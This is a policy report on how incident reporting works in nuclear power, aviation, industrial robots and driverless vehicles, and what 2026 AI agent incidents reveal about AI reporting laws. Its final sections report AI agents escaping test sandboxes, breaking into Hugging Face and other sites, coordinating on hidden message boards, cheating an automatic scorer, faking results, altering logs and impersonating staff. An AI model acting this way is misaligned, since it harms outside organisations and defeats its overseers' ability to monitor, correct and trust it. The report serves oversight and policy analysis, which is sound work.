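The NRC deals with this by weighing events as well as counting them. For a serious reported event, its engineers calculate the probability that the reactor's core would have been damaged, given what had already failed. An event with a probability above one in a million counts as a precursor to an accident. They put the corroded reactor lid at Davis-Besse at about six in a thousand, or 6,000 times the threshold. The method requires a detailed model of how a reactor can fail, which took decades to build.

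### Seven design choices and three kinds of report

Wei and Heim studied reporting in nine American industries: nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and healthcare. They found that the systems differ along seven dimensions. The table shows where the aviation and nuclear systems fall on each.

| Dimension | Options | Aviation reports to NASA | Nuclear event reports |
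|---|---|---|---|
| Policy goal | Learning or accountability | Learning | Both |
| Who reports, and to whom | Users, victims, staff, companies, outsiders or governments | Mostly staff, to NASA | Plant owners, to the NRC |
| Type of incident | Safety, rights or security | Safety | Mainly safety |
| How far the danger went | Hazard, exposure to it, near miss or harm | Mostly hazards and near misses | Listed faults, shutdowns and accidents |
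| Enforcement | Voluntary or compulsory | Voluntary | Compulsory |
| Reporter's identity | Open, confidential or anonymous | Confidential | Open |
| What happens next | Sharing, public disclosure, audit or regulatory action | Alerts and a public database | Publication, inspection and possible penalties |

An incident-reporting system meant for learning needs frank reports, so it usually has to offer confidentiality and protection from penalties, while one meant for accountability must identify who was responsible. Wei and Heim find that few systems serve both purposes, and suggest that governments may need a separate system for each. Reporting in nuclear power can serve both partly because inspectors work at every plant.

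Mandatory reporting also needs a precise definition of what to report. When the road-safety regulator made vague demands for information about defects, some carmakers denied that faults affected safety, and one later recalled cars for a fault it had said was not a safety problem. But if the threshold for reporting is too low, there will be more reports than anyone can read.

Dixon and Frase propose combining three kinds of report on AI systems. Companies would have to report certain incidents, individuals and groups could volunteer others, and members of the public, including journalists and campaigners, would have a separate channel that is easy to use. All three would use the same definitions, so that researchers could add up the results, and an independent board would investigate the worst cases. Each kind of report covers a gap in the others. Mandatory reporting misses incidents that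 the rules did not foresee, and voluntary reporting misses those at companies that prefer not to report. Public reports can reveal harm that neither the company nor its staff noticed, although few people may use a channel run by a government. In a European Commission poll cited by Wei and Heim, 81% of consumers who reported a faulty product told the shop or service provider, and only 10% told a public authority.

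Aviation's voluntary reporting may be the hardest part to copy. Wei and Heim doubt that aviation's approach would suit AI developers, which compete fiercely, are reluctant to share technical details and have almost no unions. Unions help to run some of aviation's other reporting programmes. The new laws on AI incidents mostly compel companies to report, but employees still have to be persuaded to speak. A compulsory system could make that harder, because staff will probably stop filing voluntary reports if regulators can search them for evidence of violations.

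## How oversight of industrial robots and driverless vehicles has worked

American factories have used industrial robots since the early 1960s, but the government's records of workplace deaths long had no separate category for robots. A researcher had to search those records by keyword to find out how many people robots had killed.

### Forty-one deaths

For *Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017* (2023), Layne searched a national census of fatal injuries for words such as "robot", "driverless" and "exoskeleton", then read every match to confirm that a robot had played a part. He found 41 deaths, the figure that Schneier and Ottenheimer cite. His agency, the National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH), had earlier reported 61 deaths for a shorter period, 1992 to 2015, according to Occupational Health & Safety's *NIOSH Creates Robotics Research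 Center* (2017). The counts may differ because "robot" has no settled definition. Layne believes his count is too low because some descriptions were very brief and he did not search for terms such as "manipulator".

At least 24 of the deaths happened during maintenance, often when a worker was clearing a jam, cleaning a sensor or looking for a fault. In at least 32 cases the robot made contact with the worker while moving under its own power, and 34 of the robots were fixed in place. In one accident that safety officials investigated, a moulding machine started its next cycle while a worker was on top of the robot looking for tools. The usual protection is a cage around the robot and a rule that workers cut the power and lock the switch before they enter the cage. An inspector can check both without understanding the robot's software.

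Deaths stayed between seven and nine in each period of about five years, while annual robot installations worldwide rose from about 50,000 to 400,000, so deaths per robot probably fell. The fall may be larger than it appears, because the census began to allow longer descriptions in 2011, which made later robot deaths easier to find. Better cages and sensors and more careful employers could all have contributed, and nobody has separated their effects from those of inspection.

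Inspectors could learn more by studying injuries. Robots injured operators in 369 reported accidents in South Korea between 2009 and 2019, 355 of them in manufacturing, according to *Critical Hazard Factors in the Risk Assessments of Industrial Robots*.

### General inspectors and a voluntary standard

The US workplace-safety agency, OSHA, has no binding standard specifically for industrial robots. Its inspectors apply general rules on guarding machinery and locking off power, along with every employer's duty to remove recognised hazards. OSHA also has a technical manual on robots, which it updated with NIOSH and the robot makers' association. The manual helps inspectors know what to look for, but employers don't have to follow it. OSHA and its state partners visit so few workplaces that most robots go uninspected.

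The detailed requirements are in an international standard, ISO 10218. The first part covers the robot, and the second covers its installation, including the fences, sensors and emergency stops around it. In 2025 the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) revised both parts for the first time since 2011. The new edition sets out the required safety functions in more detail and adds cybersecurity requirements, since an intruder who can change a robot's speed limit can injure someone. It also incorporates earlier guidance on collaborative robots, which work beside people without a cage and must limit their speed or force.

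Manufacturers follow this voluntary standard because customers ask for it and because a court may treat it as evidence of what a careful firm would have done. American boiler codes also began as voluntary standards, but most states later made them law.

ISO 10218 suits a robot arm bolted to the floor better than a machine that moves around. Separate standards cover driverless warehouse trucks and some other mobile robots. Humanoid robots present a new problem, because the usual safety measure for an arm is to cut the power, and a two-legged robot that loses power may fall on someone nearby. ISO has started work on another standard for industrial robots that must actively keep their balance. Only seven of Layne's 41 cases involved mobile robots, and most of the machines appear to have been traditional industrial ones, so the low death count is a poor guide to the risks of humanoids.

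### Safety functions that learn

From 20 January 2027, the European Union's Machinery Regulation will require outside certification for some robots. Manufacturers can certify most machinery themselves, but if a safety function uses machine learning and has "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour", a notified body (an independent testing organisation authorised by an EU government) must assess it. A safety function is a feature whose failure would put people in danger, such as a camera system that stops a robot arm when someone comes near.

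For such a machine, the manufacturer must:

1. assess the hazards that could arise as the machine's behaviour changes, as well as those present when it is sold
2. make sure that the machine cannot act outside its defined task and area of movement
3. make it possible to correct the machine at any time
4. enable it to record data on its safety decisions, to be kept for a year, and on the safety software installed after sale, to be kept for five years
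5. have a notified body examine a sample machine, inspect the individual machine, or approve and monitor the manufacturer's quality system.

National authorities can demand the records. An autonomous mobile machine must also let a human supervisor stop it from a distance.

The certification rule is narrow. A robot that uses machine learning to decide which box to lift does not need certification by a notified body if a conventional sensor handles the emergency stop. Manufacturers and regulators could also dispute whether "self-evolving" covers a system that finished learning before it was sold. The manufacturer chooses and pays the notified body, as Gujarat's factories did with their auditors, although the government that authorised the body can withdraw its status.

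### The American crash-reporting order

In May 2016 a Tesla running on its Autopilot software hit a truck in Florida, killing the Tesla's driver, Joshua Brown. Seven weeks later the chairman of the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) gave a speech on driverless cars without knowing about the crash, according to *We Need New Rules for Self-Driving Cars* in Issues in Science and Technology. The Florida police blamed the truck driver, and the federal road-safety regulator, NHTSA, concluded that Brown should have been watching the road. The NTSB then studied the car's data with Tesla's help. It found that the car had not detected the truck, but it could not find out why.

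In June 2021 NHTSA ordered 108 companies to report crashes, according to FreightWaves' *Daimler, Navistar, Volvo ordered to report autonomous truck crashes*. The order covers driverless systems, which do all the driving within set conditions, and driver-assistance systems such as Autopilot, which steer and control speed while a person supervises. A crash counts if the system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before it. The table gives the current requirements, as described in NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026).

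| What happened | Driverless system | Driver-assistance system |
|---|---|---|
| Someone died or went to hospital, an airbag inflated, or a vehicle hit a pedestrian, cyclist or similar road user | Within 5 days | Within 5 days |
| A tow truck removed a vehicle | Within 5 days | No report |
| Other property damage, if it probably exceeds $1,000, no other vehicle was involved, or the reporting company's vehicle did the hitting | By the 15th of the next month | No report |
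| Near miss without any impact | No report | No report |

The deadlines run from when the company hears of the crash, even if it has not yet confirmed the details. Companies originally had one day to report the worst crashes. In 2023 NHTSA added a five-day deadline for some less serious ones (Walters and Watkins, 2023, *NHTSA Amends Standing General Order on Reporting ADS- and ADAS-Involved Crashes*). The third amendment, of April 2025, abolished the one-day deadline. It also stopped requiring reports of driver-assistance crashes whose only serious result was a tow, and of many minor collisions in which another driver hit a driverless car.

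Late in 2024 President-elect Trump's transition team recommended scrapping NHTSA's crash-reporting order, and sources close to Tesla's executives said the company hated it, according to Engadget's *Trump's team reportedly wants to end NHTSA reporting requirement for car crashes*. The administration shortened the order instead. In May 2026 NHTSA asked the White House budget office to approve it for three more years in its existing form. Mondaq's *NHTSA to Propose Rule Codifying Crash Reporting Requirements* gave November 2025 as the expected date for a proposal to make the order permanent, but six months after that date NHTSA was still only planning one.

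Reporting takes companies little time. NHTSA expects about 9,600 reports a year, each taking two hours of staff time. Across about 110 companies, that would average roughly 175 hours each per year.

### What the crash data can compare

NHTSA uses the reports to decide which crashes to investigate. By late 2024, the reports had contributed to investigations of crashes involving six companies. In October 2024, the agency opened an inquiry into 2.4 million Teslas after four reported crashes in fog, sun glare or other poor visibility. One of the crashes killed a pedestrian.

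The reports are much less useful for deciding which company is safest. NHTSA states that it did not design the order for "apples-to-apples" comparisons, and it declined to add mileage to the reporting requirements because this would burden companies more. Tesla accounted for 40 of the 45 fatal crashes reported by late 2024, but Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor, told Reuters that Tesla had more cars with these systems on the road and collected more crash data from them than its competitors did. A carmaker whose vehicles send back no data may never hear about a crash, so better monitoring can make a company look more dangerous.

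In Los Angeles County, reported crashes involving Waymo's driverless taxis rose from 69 in 2024 to 219 in 2025, while Waymo also put many more cars on the road, according to the Los Angeles Times' *L.A. now has more driverless cars, involved in more crashes* (2026). Of the 186 crashes reported in the county by early October 2026, more than 80% caused no apparent injury, and 82 happened while the Waymo was standing still. The 2025 amendment removed many such minor crashes from the reports, so later figures are not comparable with earlier ones. Companies claim lower injury rates than human drivers, but experts told the newspaper that the data come from limited operating conditions.

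The public sees less crash information than NHTSA does. Tesla's Cybercab, a taxi without a steering wheel or pedals, was in eight reported crashes within two months of its launch in Austin. Four of them happened during tests with a person supervising, and Tesla withheld its descriptions of all four as confidential business information, according to UA.News' *Tesla Cybercab involved in eight crashes in the US in two months*. Readers therefore can't tell who was at fault in those four. Hill and Parkinson (2026) raise the same problem with fatal crashes in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*.

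NHTSA doesn't require anyone to verify a report before the company files it, because verification would delay the warning. The agency looks for missing reports by checking police records, news coverage and complaints. Late reports are easier to spot than missing ones, because NHTSA only has to compare the date of the crash with the date of the report. In August 2025 the agency opened an audit of Tesla, which had reported some crashes "several months or more" after they happened. According to Claims Journal, Tesla blamed a data collection problem, which it said it had fixed.

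### Waymo and the school buses

American drivers must stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing. In September 2025 an Atlanta television station aired video of a Waymo driving around one. NHTSA opened an investigation the next month because of the coverage, according to WBHM's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses*. The crash-reporting order would not have revealed the problem, because the car hit nobody.

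NHTSA judged there had probably been earlier cases of Waymo's cars illegally passing school buses, since the cars were driving about two million miles a week. The school district in Austin, Texas, then documented 19 such cases and asked Waymo to stay off the roads while children were travelling to and from school. Tanya Topka, the head of NHTSA's defects office, asked Waymo whether it would comply and whether it planned a recall. Waymo agreed to a recall but would not suspend service, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). It believed its latest software had made the cars safe enough. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) explains that some cars had stopped for a bus, or begun to, and then driven on too early.

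Waymo's recall covered 3,067 vehicles, all of which already had the new software, but the violations continued. The NTSB is investigating two violations from January 2026 and other incidents in Austin. On 6 November 2026, NHTSA began examining whether the fix had worked. According to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*, most of the reported incidents happened after 17 November 2025, the date by which Waymo said all its cars had the new software.

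A software recall is much faster than replacing a part in thousands of cars, but the regulator still has to check that the new software works. It could do this in Austin because the school district kept its own count of failures to stop for school buses. Earlier in 2026, NHTSA rejected suggestions that companies should report near misses, again because of the reporting burden. A narrower duty to report failures to stop for a school bus or an emergency vehicle would have covered these cases without requiring a report of every hard stop.

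### What Cruise left out

On the night of 2 October 2023, a hit-and-run driver in San Francisco struck a pedestrian and knocked her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi braked but still hit her, then stopped. Its software wrongly classified the collision as a side impact and made the car pull over, the usual response to a minor crash. The woman was trapped underneath and was dragged about 20 feet. She survived with severe injuries.

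Cruise staff met officials from California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) the next day. More than 100 Cruise employees already knew about the dragging, according to a review the company later commissioned from the law firm Quinn Emanuel. At the meeting, the staff relied on a video to show what had happened and did not mention the dragging aloud. Cruise said it had played the whole video, but the DMV said it had seen only the part up to the first stop. The law firm found that a poor internet connection had interfered with the video in some of Cruise's meetings with officials. Cruise also left the dragging out of its statements to journalists and its first written reports to NHTSA under the crash-reporting order.

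The DMV learned about the dragging from another government agency and received the full video on 13 October. On 24 October it suspended Cruise's permits to run cars without a safety driver, saying that the cars were unsafe and that the company had misrepresented safety information. Cruise stopped driverless service across the country two days later. In November it recalled 950 cars to fix their software, and its chief executive resigned.

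The financial penalties came later and were small for a company of this size:

- California's utilities commission, which licenses taxi services, settled for $112,500.
- NHTSA imposed a $1.5 million penalty and closer reporting requirements for at least two years.
- The US Justice Department charged Cruise with filing a false report to influence a federal investigation. Cruise admitted this and paid a $500,000 fine under an agreement that postponed prosecution.

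The fines add up to about $2.1 million. General Motors had spent more than $10 billion on Cruise by the time it ended the robotaxi programme in December 2024, citing the cost and growing competition. The suspension of its permits hurt Cruise far more than the fines did. NHTSA does not license driverless taxi services, so a company that operates in a state without a permit system has less to lose by giving an incomplete account.

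Quinn Emanuel found poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude at Cruise, but no evidence that its leaders had set out to deceive regulators. If that is correct, regulators can't protect themselves just by identifying dishonest companies. Cruise's account was incomplete partly because its staff decided what officials needed to hear. A rule requiring Cruise to hand over the full video and the vehicle's logs automatically would have removed that choice.

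The circumstances of the crash also made the omission easier to discover. It happened on a public street, emergency crews attended, several agencies were asking questions, and one of them told another what it knew. A failure with no injuries or outside witnesses would be much easier to leave out of a report.

### Britain's duty of candour

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 addresses several of these weaknesses. Before a vehicle can legally drive itself, the government must be satisfied that it will be as safe as a careful and competent human driver. A company must take legal responsibility for how the vehicle drives, and an operator needs a licence to run it without a responsible person on board.

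American carmakers certify their own vehicles. NHTSA began auditing Tesla's certification of the Cybercab on 3 September 2026, the day the vehicle entered commercial service, according to the agency's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026). NHTSA also wants to develop tests of driving competence before the end of President Trump's term, according to Stillman's *US aims to set guardrails for autonomous vehicle behavior*. But in June 2026 it withdrew its proposal for a voluntary federal programme to evaluate driverless vehicles, according to Mondaq's *NHTSA Proposes Updates To Federal Brake Standards For Autonomous Vehicles* (2026).

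The British Act makes it a crime for a responsible company or licensed operator to give false safety information or withhold required information. The Law Commissions, the official bodies that proposed the scheme, called this obligation a duty of candour. Individuals as well as companies can be prosecuted, and the penalties are heavier if the missing information concerned a danger that later killed or seriously injured someone. Cruise's false report was already a crime in the United States, but the British rules are specific to driverless vehicles and cover information given before an accident as well as after one.

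The Act also creates statutory inspectors to investigate incidents. They can enter premises and demand evidence, but their purpose, like the NTSB's, is to find causes and reduce future risk rather than to assign blame. They could begin with the car's data instead of the company's summary.

None of this has yet been tested in practice. In June 2025 the government said it would allow small pilots of driverless taxis and buses from spring 2026, under a separate permit scheme, and bring the full Act into force in the second half of 2027. On that timetable, the main system of authorisation, investigation and penalties will begin more than three years after Parliament passed the Act.

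### How a nuclear inspectorate prepares

Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) began preparing for AI in nuclear plants before operators had given it control of anything important. In 2020, ONR commissioned a first study from Adelard, a safety consultancy. ONR's *The Impact of AI/ML on Nuclear Regulation* (2021) found that the regulator's safety principles were sound but that inspectors would need new guidance to apply them to machine learning.

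The UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation expects two kinds of evidence for safety software. The operator must show that engineers built the software well and provide independent checks of the finished product. Machine learning weakens both kinds of evidence. Engineers don't write the rules that a trained model follows, so a reviewer cannot trace each rule back to a design decision. Tests can also miss a fault that lies between two test cases, even if the model passes both.

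In 2023 ONR supported a trial in which Adelard helped write example safety cases for AI systems and identified the parts that were hardest to justify. ONR published its own strategy in April 2024 and joint principles with its American and Canadian counterparts that September. Adelard's *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026) examined which kinds of AI an operator could realistically justify.

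Adelard considers systems that keep learning in service especially difficult. The operator would have to show that every possible change in the system's behaviour was safe, which is "likely to be infeasible in most cases". Its study therefore mostly assumes that the AI has stopped learning before it enters service. But the EU's Machinery Regulation lets a maker seek certification for a safety function that continues to change. It is not clear how a notified body could obtain the evidence that Adelard thinks is missing.

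For systems that do not change, Adelard recommends judging the whole installation instead of trying to prove that the AI itself is reliable. For example, if an AI program adjusts a pump to save energy, a simpler device could monitor the pressure and take over when it leaves a safe range. The plant would then stay safe even if the program gave a bad instruction, and the safety case would depend mainly on the simpler device, which engineers know how to test. This works only if engineers can define the safe range in advance. It also helps less if people have to do the monitoring, since Adelard warns that they would need to recognise unfamiliar kinds of AI failure as those failures emerged.

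Unlike NHTSA, ONR must give permission before operators make important changes, so it could study the problem for years without the technology spreading. Adelard also warns that AI could enter a nuclear plant less visibly, because ordinary commercial software will increasingly contain code written by language models. An inspectorate that examined only products labelled as AI would miss that code.

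## What the AI agent incidents of 2026 show about reporting

Unlike British nuclear operators, American AI developers can train and test a new system without a regulator's permission. Several of the most serious AI incidents of 2026 happened during this work. AI agents escaped the environments meant to contain them and entered other organisations' computers. The incidents caused no known deaths or injuries, so they are a good test of whether reporting laws can reveal problems before they become catastrophes.

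### The warnings before the Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, OpenAI was measuring how well two of its models could attack computer systems. It had switched off some of their usual safeguards to get an accurate result, and it ran the agents on a network that it meant to keep isolated from the internet. Between 11 and 13 July the agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. They ran their own code on 41 of its servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to the technical report that OpenAI published in August. The report gives this sequence of events:

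- **8 May:** during training, an agent without internet access tries to break out and fails.
- **About 26 May:** agents get online without permission. An OpenAI team notices some of this, and also sees that agents are leaving messages for one another on an internal server.
- **27 June:** a security alert leads staff to the improvised message board. They decide that the test can continue.
- **5 July:** after an outage, staff find that agents have taken control of the server. They take it offline and make repairs, and testing resumes on 7 July.
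- **8 July:** agents set up a new message board and get online again.
- **11–13 July:** agents break into Hugging Face.
- **16 July:** Hugging Face announces the break-in without knowing who was behind it.
- **19–20 July:** another alert leads OpenAI to investigate. It finds Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files, and the two companies realise that they may be looking at the same event.
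- **21 July:** OpenAI discloses its role.

Hugging Face found and stopped the break-in by itself. OpenAI first contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, as a customer worried about its own data. If Hugging Face had kept quiet, OpenAI might have taken much longer to connect its agents with an attack on another company.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) lists several warnings that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, some of them could have led to an earlier response. It also says that in early July the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not know about the message board or its significance. This is a problem for any law that requires a company to report what it has discovered, because one team may know something that the people who file reports do not.

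Safety managers disagree about whether small accidents predict large ones. Here the connection is fairly direct, because the events of May were part of the cause of the July incident as well as a warning of it. In the weeks when an earlier message board and unauthorised internet access were available, OpenAI trained the agents that later set up the July board. Axios adds that some models received rewards in training after using methods OpenAI had not intended, which can reinforce the behaviour.

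### What the outside investigators could examine

OpenAI asked two nonprofit research groups, METR and Redwood Research, to study what the agents had done. According to beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), three researchers spent a total of six days at OpenAI's offices and read about 1,300 transcripts, including the models' written reasoning. About 1,200 agents had used the message board, and 700 had joined the attack.

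An independent investigation changed the explanation of the incident. In July, OpenAI had said that the models thought Hugging Face might hold the answers to their test, according to KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, says that the agents had found a way to cheat on any task within four hours. They most often said they joined the attack to learn how the automatic scorer worked, so that they could get their cheating past it. A developer who believed the first explanation might just keep test answers off the internet, which would not stop agents from attacking someone to study a scorer.

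The agents also tried to falsify the evidence. More than 96 of the transcripts contained faked results, though the investigators found only tests that were easy to notice. The agents altered some activity logs, but the investigators did not see them change the original records behind the transcripts. An inquiry that relied on the altered logs could have reached the wrong conclusion.

Unlike Gujarat's factory auditors, who were paid by the factories they audited, METR and Redwood took no payment from OpenAI. But they had agreed to study only the agents' behaviour, reasoning and collaboration, not the quality of OpenAI's safeguards, the full extent of the security breach, or whether OpenAI had investigated properly. By contrast, the US board that investigates air crashes decides for itself what to examine. Nearly all of METR and Redwood's data came from 7–13 July, so they did not examine the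 warnings in May or the events of 19 July, when agents gained deep access to OpenAI's own systems.

OpenAI covered some of these subjects in its own report, with help from CrowdStrike, a security firm retained to assist the company's lawyers. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) says that OpenAI left out the exact instructions it had given the agents. Without them, outsiders can't easily judge how much the task's wording contributed to the attack.

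### Four other incidents

| Incident | When it happened | When it came out | How it came out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three organisations breached by Anthropic's models | Tests going back to April | 30 July | Anthropic announced it |
| Dormant German wiki | Spring | By early September | Outside researchers found it |
| Australian Medicare portal | 18 June | 10 September | Australia's government received a report |
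| Epoch AI's website | October | 13 November | Epoch AI and the testing firm both published reports |

Anthropic made its announcement nine days after OpenAI's. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reports that three Anthropic models breached three organisations during badly configured tests, and that a malicious software package from one of the models ran on 15 systems. Meta has also said that its models hacked real systems during testing. OpenAI's disclosure may have encouraged the others, but the dates alone are not enough to tell.

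The German case lasted much longer. OpenAI's agents exchanged messages on an abandoned wiki for two months and left about 18,000 posts, according to TNW's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. No monitoring caught it. OpenAI confirmed the incident on 5 September, although Reuters had found that its leaders knew about it weeks before the company said anything. A reporting duty could not have helped until OpenAI noticed the problem, but it could have shortened the delay before the company told anyone.

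The Australian government received the report 84 days after an AI agent accessed the portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. California's law would not have sped this up, because it directs reports to a state office, and European law directs them to European authorities. A country whose systems an agent enters may therefore depend on the developer to report the incident voluntarily or on a foreign regulator to pass the report on.

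In the October case, the testing firm Trajectory Labs gave agents an impossible task and told them never to give up. The agents searched the live website of Epoch AI, a research group, for answers that did not exist. They looked for weaknesses in the site and impersonated Epoch staff. Trajectory redirected them to a copy of the site, but they worked out that it was a copy and twice went back to the real one. According to *Incident reports as the practical AI regulator* (Neely, 2026), Trajectory admitted in its report to a gap in oversight while a manager was on medical leave. Epoch proposed that testers obtain informed consent beforehand, monitor agents during the test and report fully afterwards.

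No regulator required either report. Neely sees this as evidence that voluntary disclosure can work before there is regulation, as it did when insurers began inspecting ships and electrical goods. He thinks each organisation was candid partly because it knew the other would publish. That pressure depends on a victim who notices the incident and is willing to talk about it. Nobody was watching the abandoned wiki, and a company that loses customer data may prefer to keep quiet as much as the developer does.

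### Why California received no report

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the largest AI models to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), a copy of the Act, defines four:

1. unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), or their theft or alteration, if this causes death or injury
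2. harm from a catastrophic risk, which the Act defines as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident
3. loss of control of a model, if this causes death or injury
4. a model's use of deception to get around its developer's controls or monitoring, if this shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe and happens outside an evaluation designed to produce such behaviour.

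At a hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the governor's emergency office said that the Hugging Face break-in "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local. Losing control of a model counts only if someone dies or is injured. The break-in hurt nobody, and there is no sign that it caused $1 billion of damage, so only the fourth definition could have applied.

The law excludes evaluations designed to make a model deceive its developer. KQED explains that this covers the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running, but OpenAI's was designed to measure hacking, and the first escapes, in May, happened in training. OpenAI could reply that the agents were mostly trying to fool an automatic scorer, and that METR and Redwood found they rarely seemed motivated to deceive people. It could also dispute that the incident showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The officials' reading is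 therefore defensible, but the fourth definition leaves a lot to interpretation, initially by the company itself.

Legislators had chosen a high threshold. According to an analysis by the California Legislature, they narrowed some definitions to incidents that actually cause harm and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, believes his earlier bill, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have covered the break-in. The governor's office says lawmakers designed SB 53 to be updated, but the Act's yearly review covers only the definitions of which models and developers fall under the law, not the definition of an incident.

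The Act also applies only to companies that train frontier models. A firm such as Trajectory Labs, which tests other companies' models, would not have to report even a test that injured someone.

### Why the European Union was notified

OpenAI notified the EU about the Hugging Face incident, according to GovAI's September 2026 policy brief, *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents "without undue delay", according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. The Act's definition, quoted in DLA Piper (2025), has no $1 billion threshold and includes death, serious harm to health or property, and disruption of critical infrastructure.

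Even so, the law may not have required a report. TNW notes that the duty begins when a developer places a model on the market, and OpenAI never released the research model that did most of the hacking. The other model involved, GPT-5.6 Sol, is now on sale, but METR and Redwood estimate that it accounted for only about 5% of the activity. OpenAI has also signed the EU's voluntary code of practice, which has a separate deadline for cybersecurity breaches. OpenAI may have reported because of the code, or out of caution about a law that was about to become enforceable.

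The European Commission confirmed that it later also received a report about the German wiki, but would not say when OpenAI sent it. Without that date, outsiders cannot judge whether the company met the standard of "without undue delay".

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). As amended, it closely follows California's definitions, so its shorter reporting deadline would probably not have led to a report on Hugging Face.

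| | California | New York | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | August 2025, with fines from August 2026 |
| Deadline | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours | "Without undue delay"; under the code, 2 days for critical infrastructure, 5 for cybersecurity breaches, 10 for deaths and 15 for other serious harm |
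| Who receives the report | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | The Commission's AI Office |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, or $3 million for a repeat | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

California's penalty applies only to developers with revenue above $500 million a year, and only the state's attorney general can sue for it. If a hidden incident has a 1% chance of coming to light, the expected penalty is at most $10,000, which is trivial for such a company. In Europe, a developer with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined €600 million, which makes the expected fine €6 million at the same 1% chance.

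After the first report, companies that follow the EU's code must also send updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025). But when the EU's enforcement powers began in August, the unit responsible for using them had 36 people, according to TNW.

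### Protection for employees who speak up

Some OpenAI employees knew in May that agents were getting online without permission, so one of them could have warned the authorities weeks before the break-in. SB 53 prohibits a developer from punishing employees who report a serious danger, or from using contracts to silence them, but only if their work involves assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who came across the message board while training a model might not have been protected. Legislators also removed contractors from the protections.

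A protected employee can go to the attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with the power to investigate. The list does not mention the press or the Office of Emergency Services, which receives incident reports. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the Act or that its work poses a "specific and substantial danger" from a catastrophic risk. Unauthorised internet access in a training run might not have seemed serious enough.

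The protections are strong for those who qualify. An employee who sues needs to show only that the report probably contributed to the punishment. The company must then provide clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action without the report. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel, give the employee who made a report monthly updates, and share the reports with officers and directors at least every quarter. The channel could help with the problem OpenAI described, in which one team knew about the message board but senior staff did not.

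Other employees in California can rely on the state's general whistleblower law, which protects people who report lawbreaking but is less helpful when the worrying event is legal. New York's RAISE Act has no whistleblower protections, but the state's labour law covers reports of a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. The EU's general whistleblower directive has applied to breaches of the AI Act since August 2026 and protects contractors and former staff as well as employees.

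### Seven proposed changes

GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI policy, recommends that lawmakers:

1. require reports of near misses
2. cover incidents during training, evaluation and internal use
3. require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses
4. make it easier to trace an agent to whoever runs it
5. specify which data developers must preserve
6. try out safe harbours to encourage early and candid reports
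7. require developers to plan repairs, check that they make them, and share the lessons across the industry.

The first two changes could have produced a warning before the Hugging Face break-in. If California's 15-day deadline had applied to the unauthorised internet access of 26 May, the state would have received a report by 10 June, a month before the attack. The report might not have made a difference, because SB 53 requires the Office of Emergency Services to review reports but gives it no power to stop a test. The office would also have needed staff who understood why the message board mattered.

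Tracing would have helped Hugging Face, which could tell that it was under automated attack but not that the agents belonged to OpenAI. A label on each agent might have revealed their owner within hours. But agents that could fake transcript entries might also remove or forge a label, so labels would work best if the developer's network added them, beyond the agents' reach. The attempts to alter logs are a reason to store records where agents can't change them, too.

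The seventh change addresses a failure that reports alone would not have fixed. OpenAI made repairs in early July and resumed testing, but the agents got online again the next day by a different route. An outside reviewer might have asked for a longer pause, but only one with considerable technical skill could have known that the repairs were inadequate.

### Overload, secrecy and legal exposure

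AI agents could generate a very large number of near misses. If they made ten million attempts at tasks during a month of training and tried something forbidden in one of every 10,000 attempts, a developer required to report every near miss would have to file 1,000 reports that month. The Future Society's *Serious AI Incident Prevention & Preparedness*, an account of a meeting of 36 experts in December 2025, recommends compulsory reports for severe incidents and voluntary ones for near misses. Voluntary reporting works in aviation partly because thousands of pilots can each file a report. Only a few companies train frontier models, so if one of them didn't report, it would leave a large gap in the record.

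A narrower duty would be more practical than either proposal. Developers could be required to report any case in which an agent reached a network, account or computer that was off limits, and only to log failed attempts. That rule would have required a report of the events of 26 May but not of the failed attempt of 8 May. According to The Decoder, METR similarly wants companies to log such incidents systematically and investigate the most serious ones in depth, ideally with independent researchers. METR's risk report documented dozens of incidents across the major AI companies, so a small office would have plenty of work even under the narrower duty.

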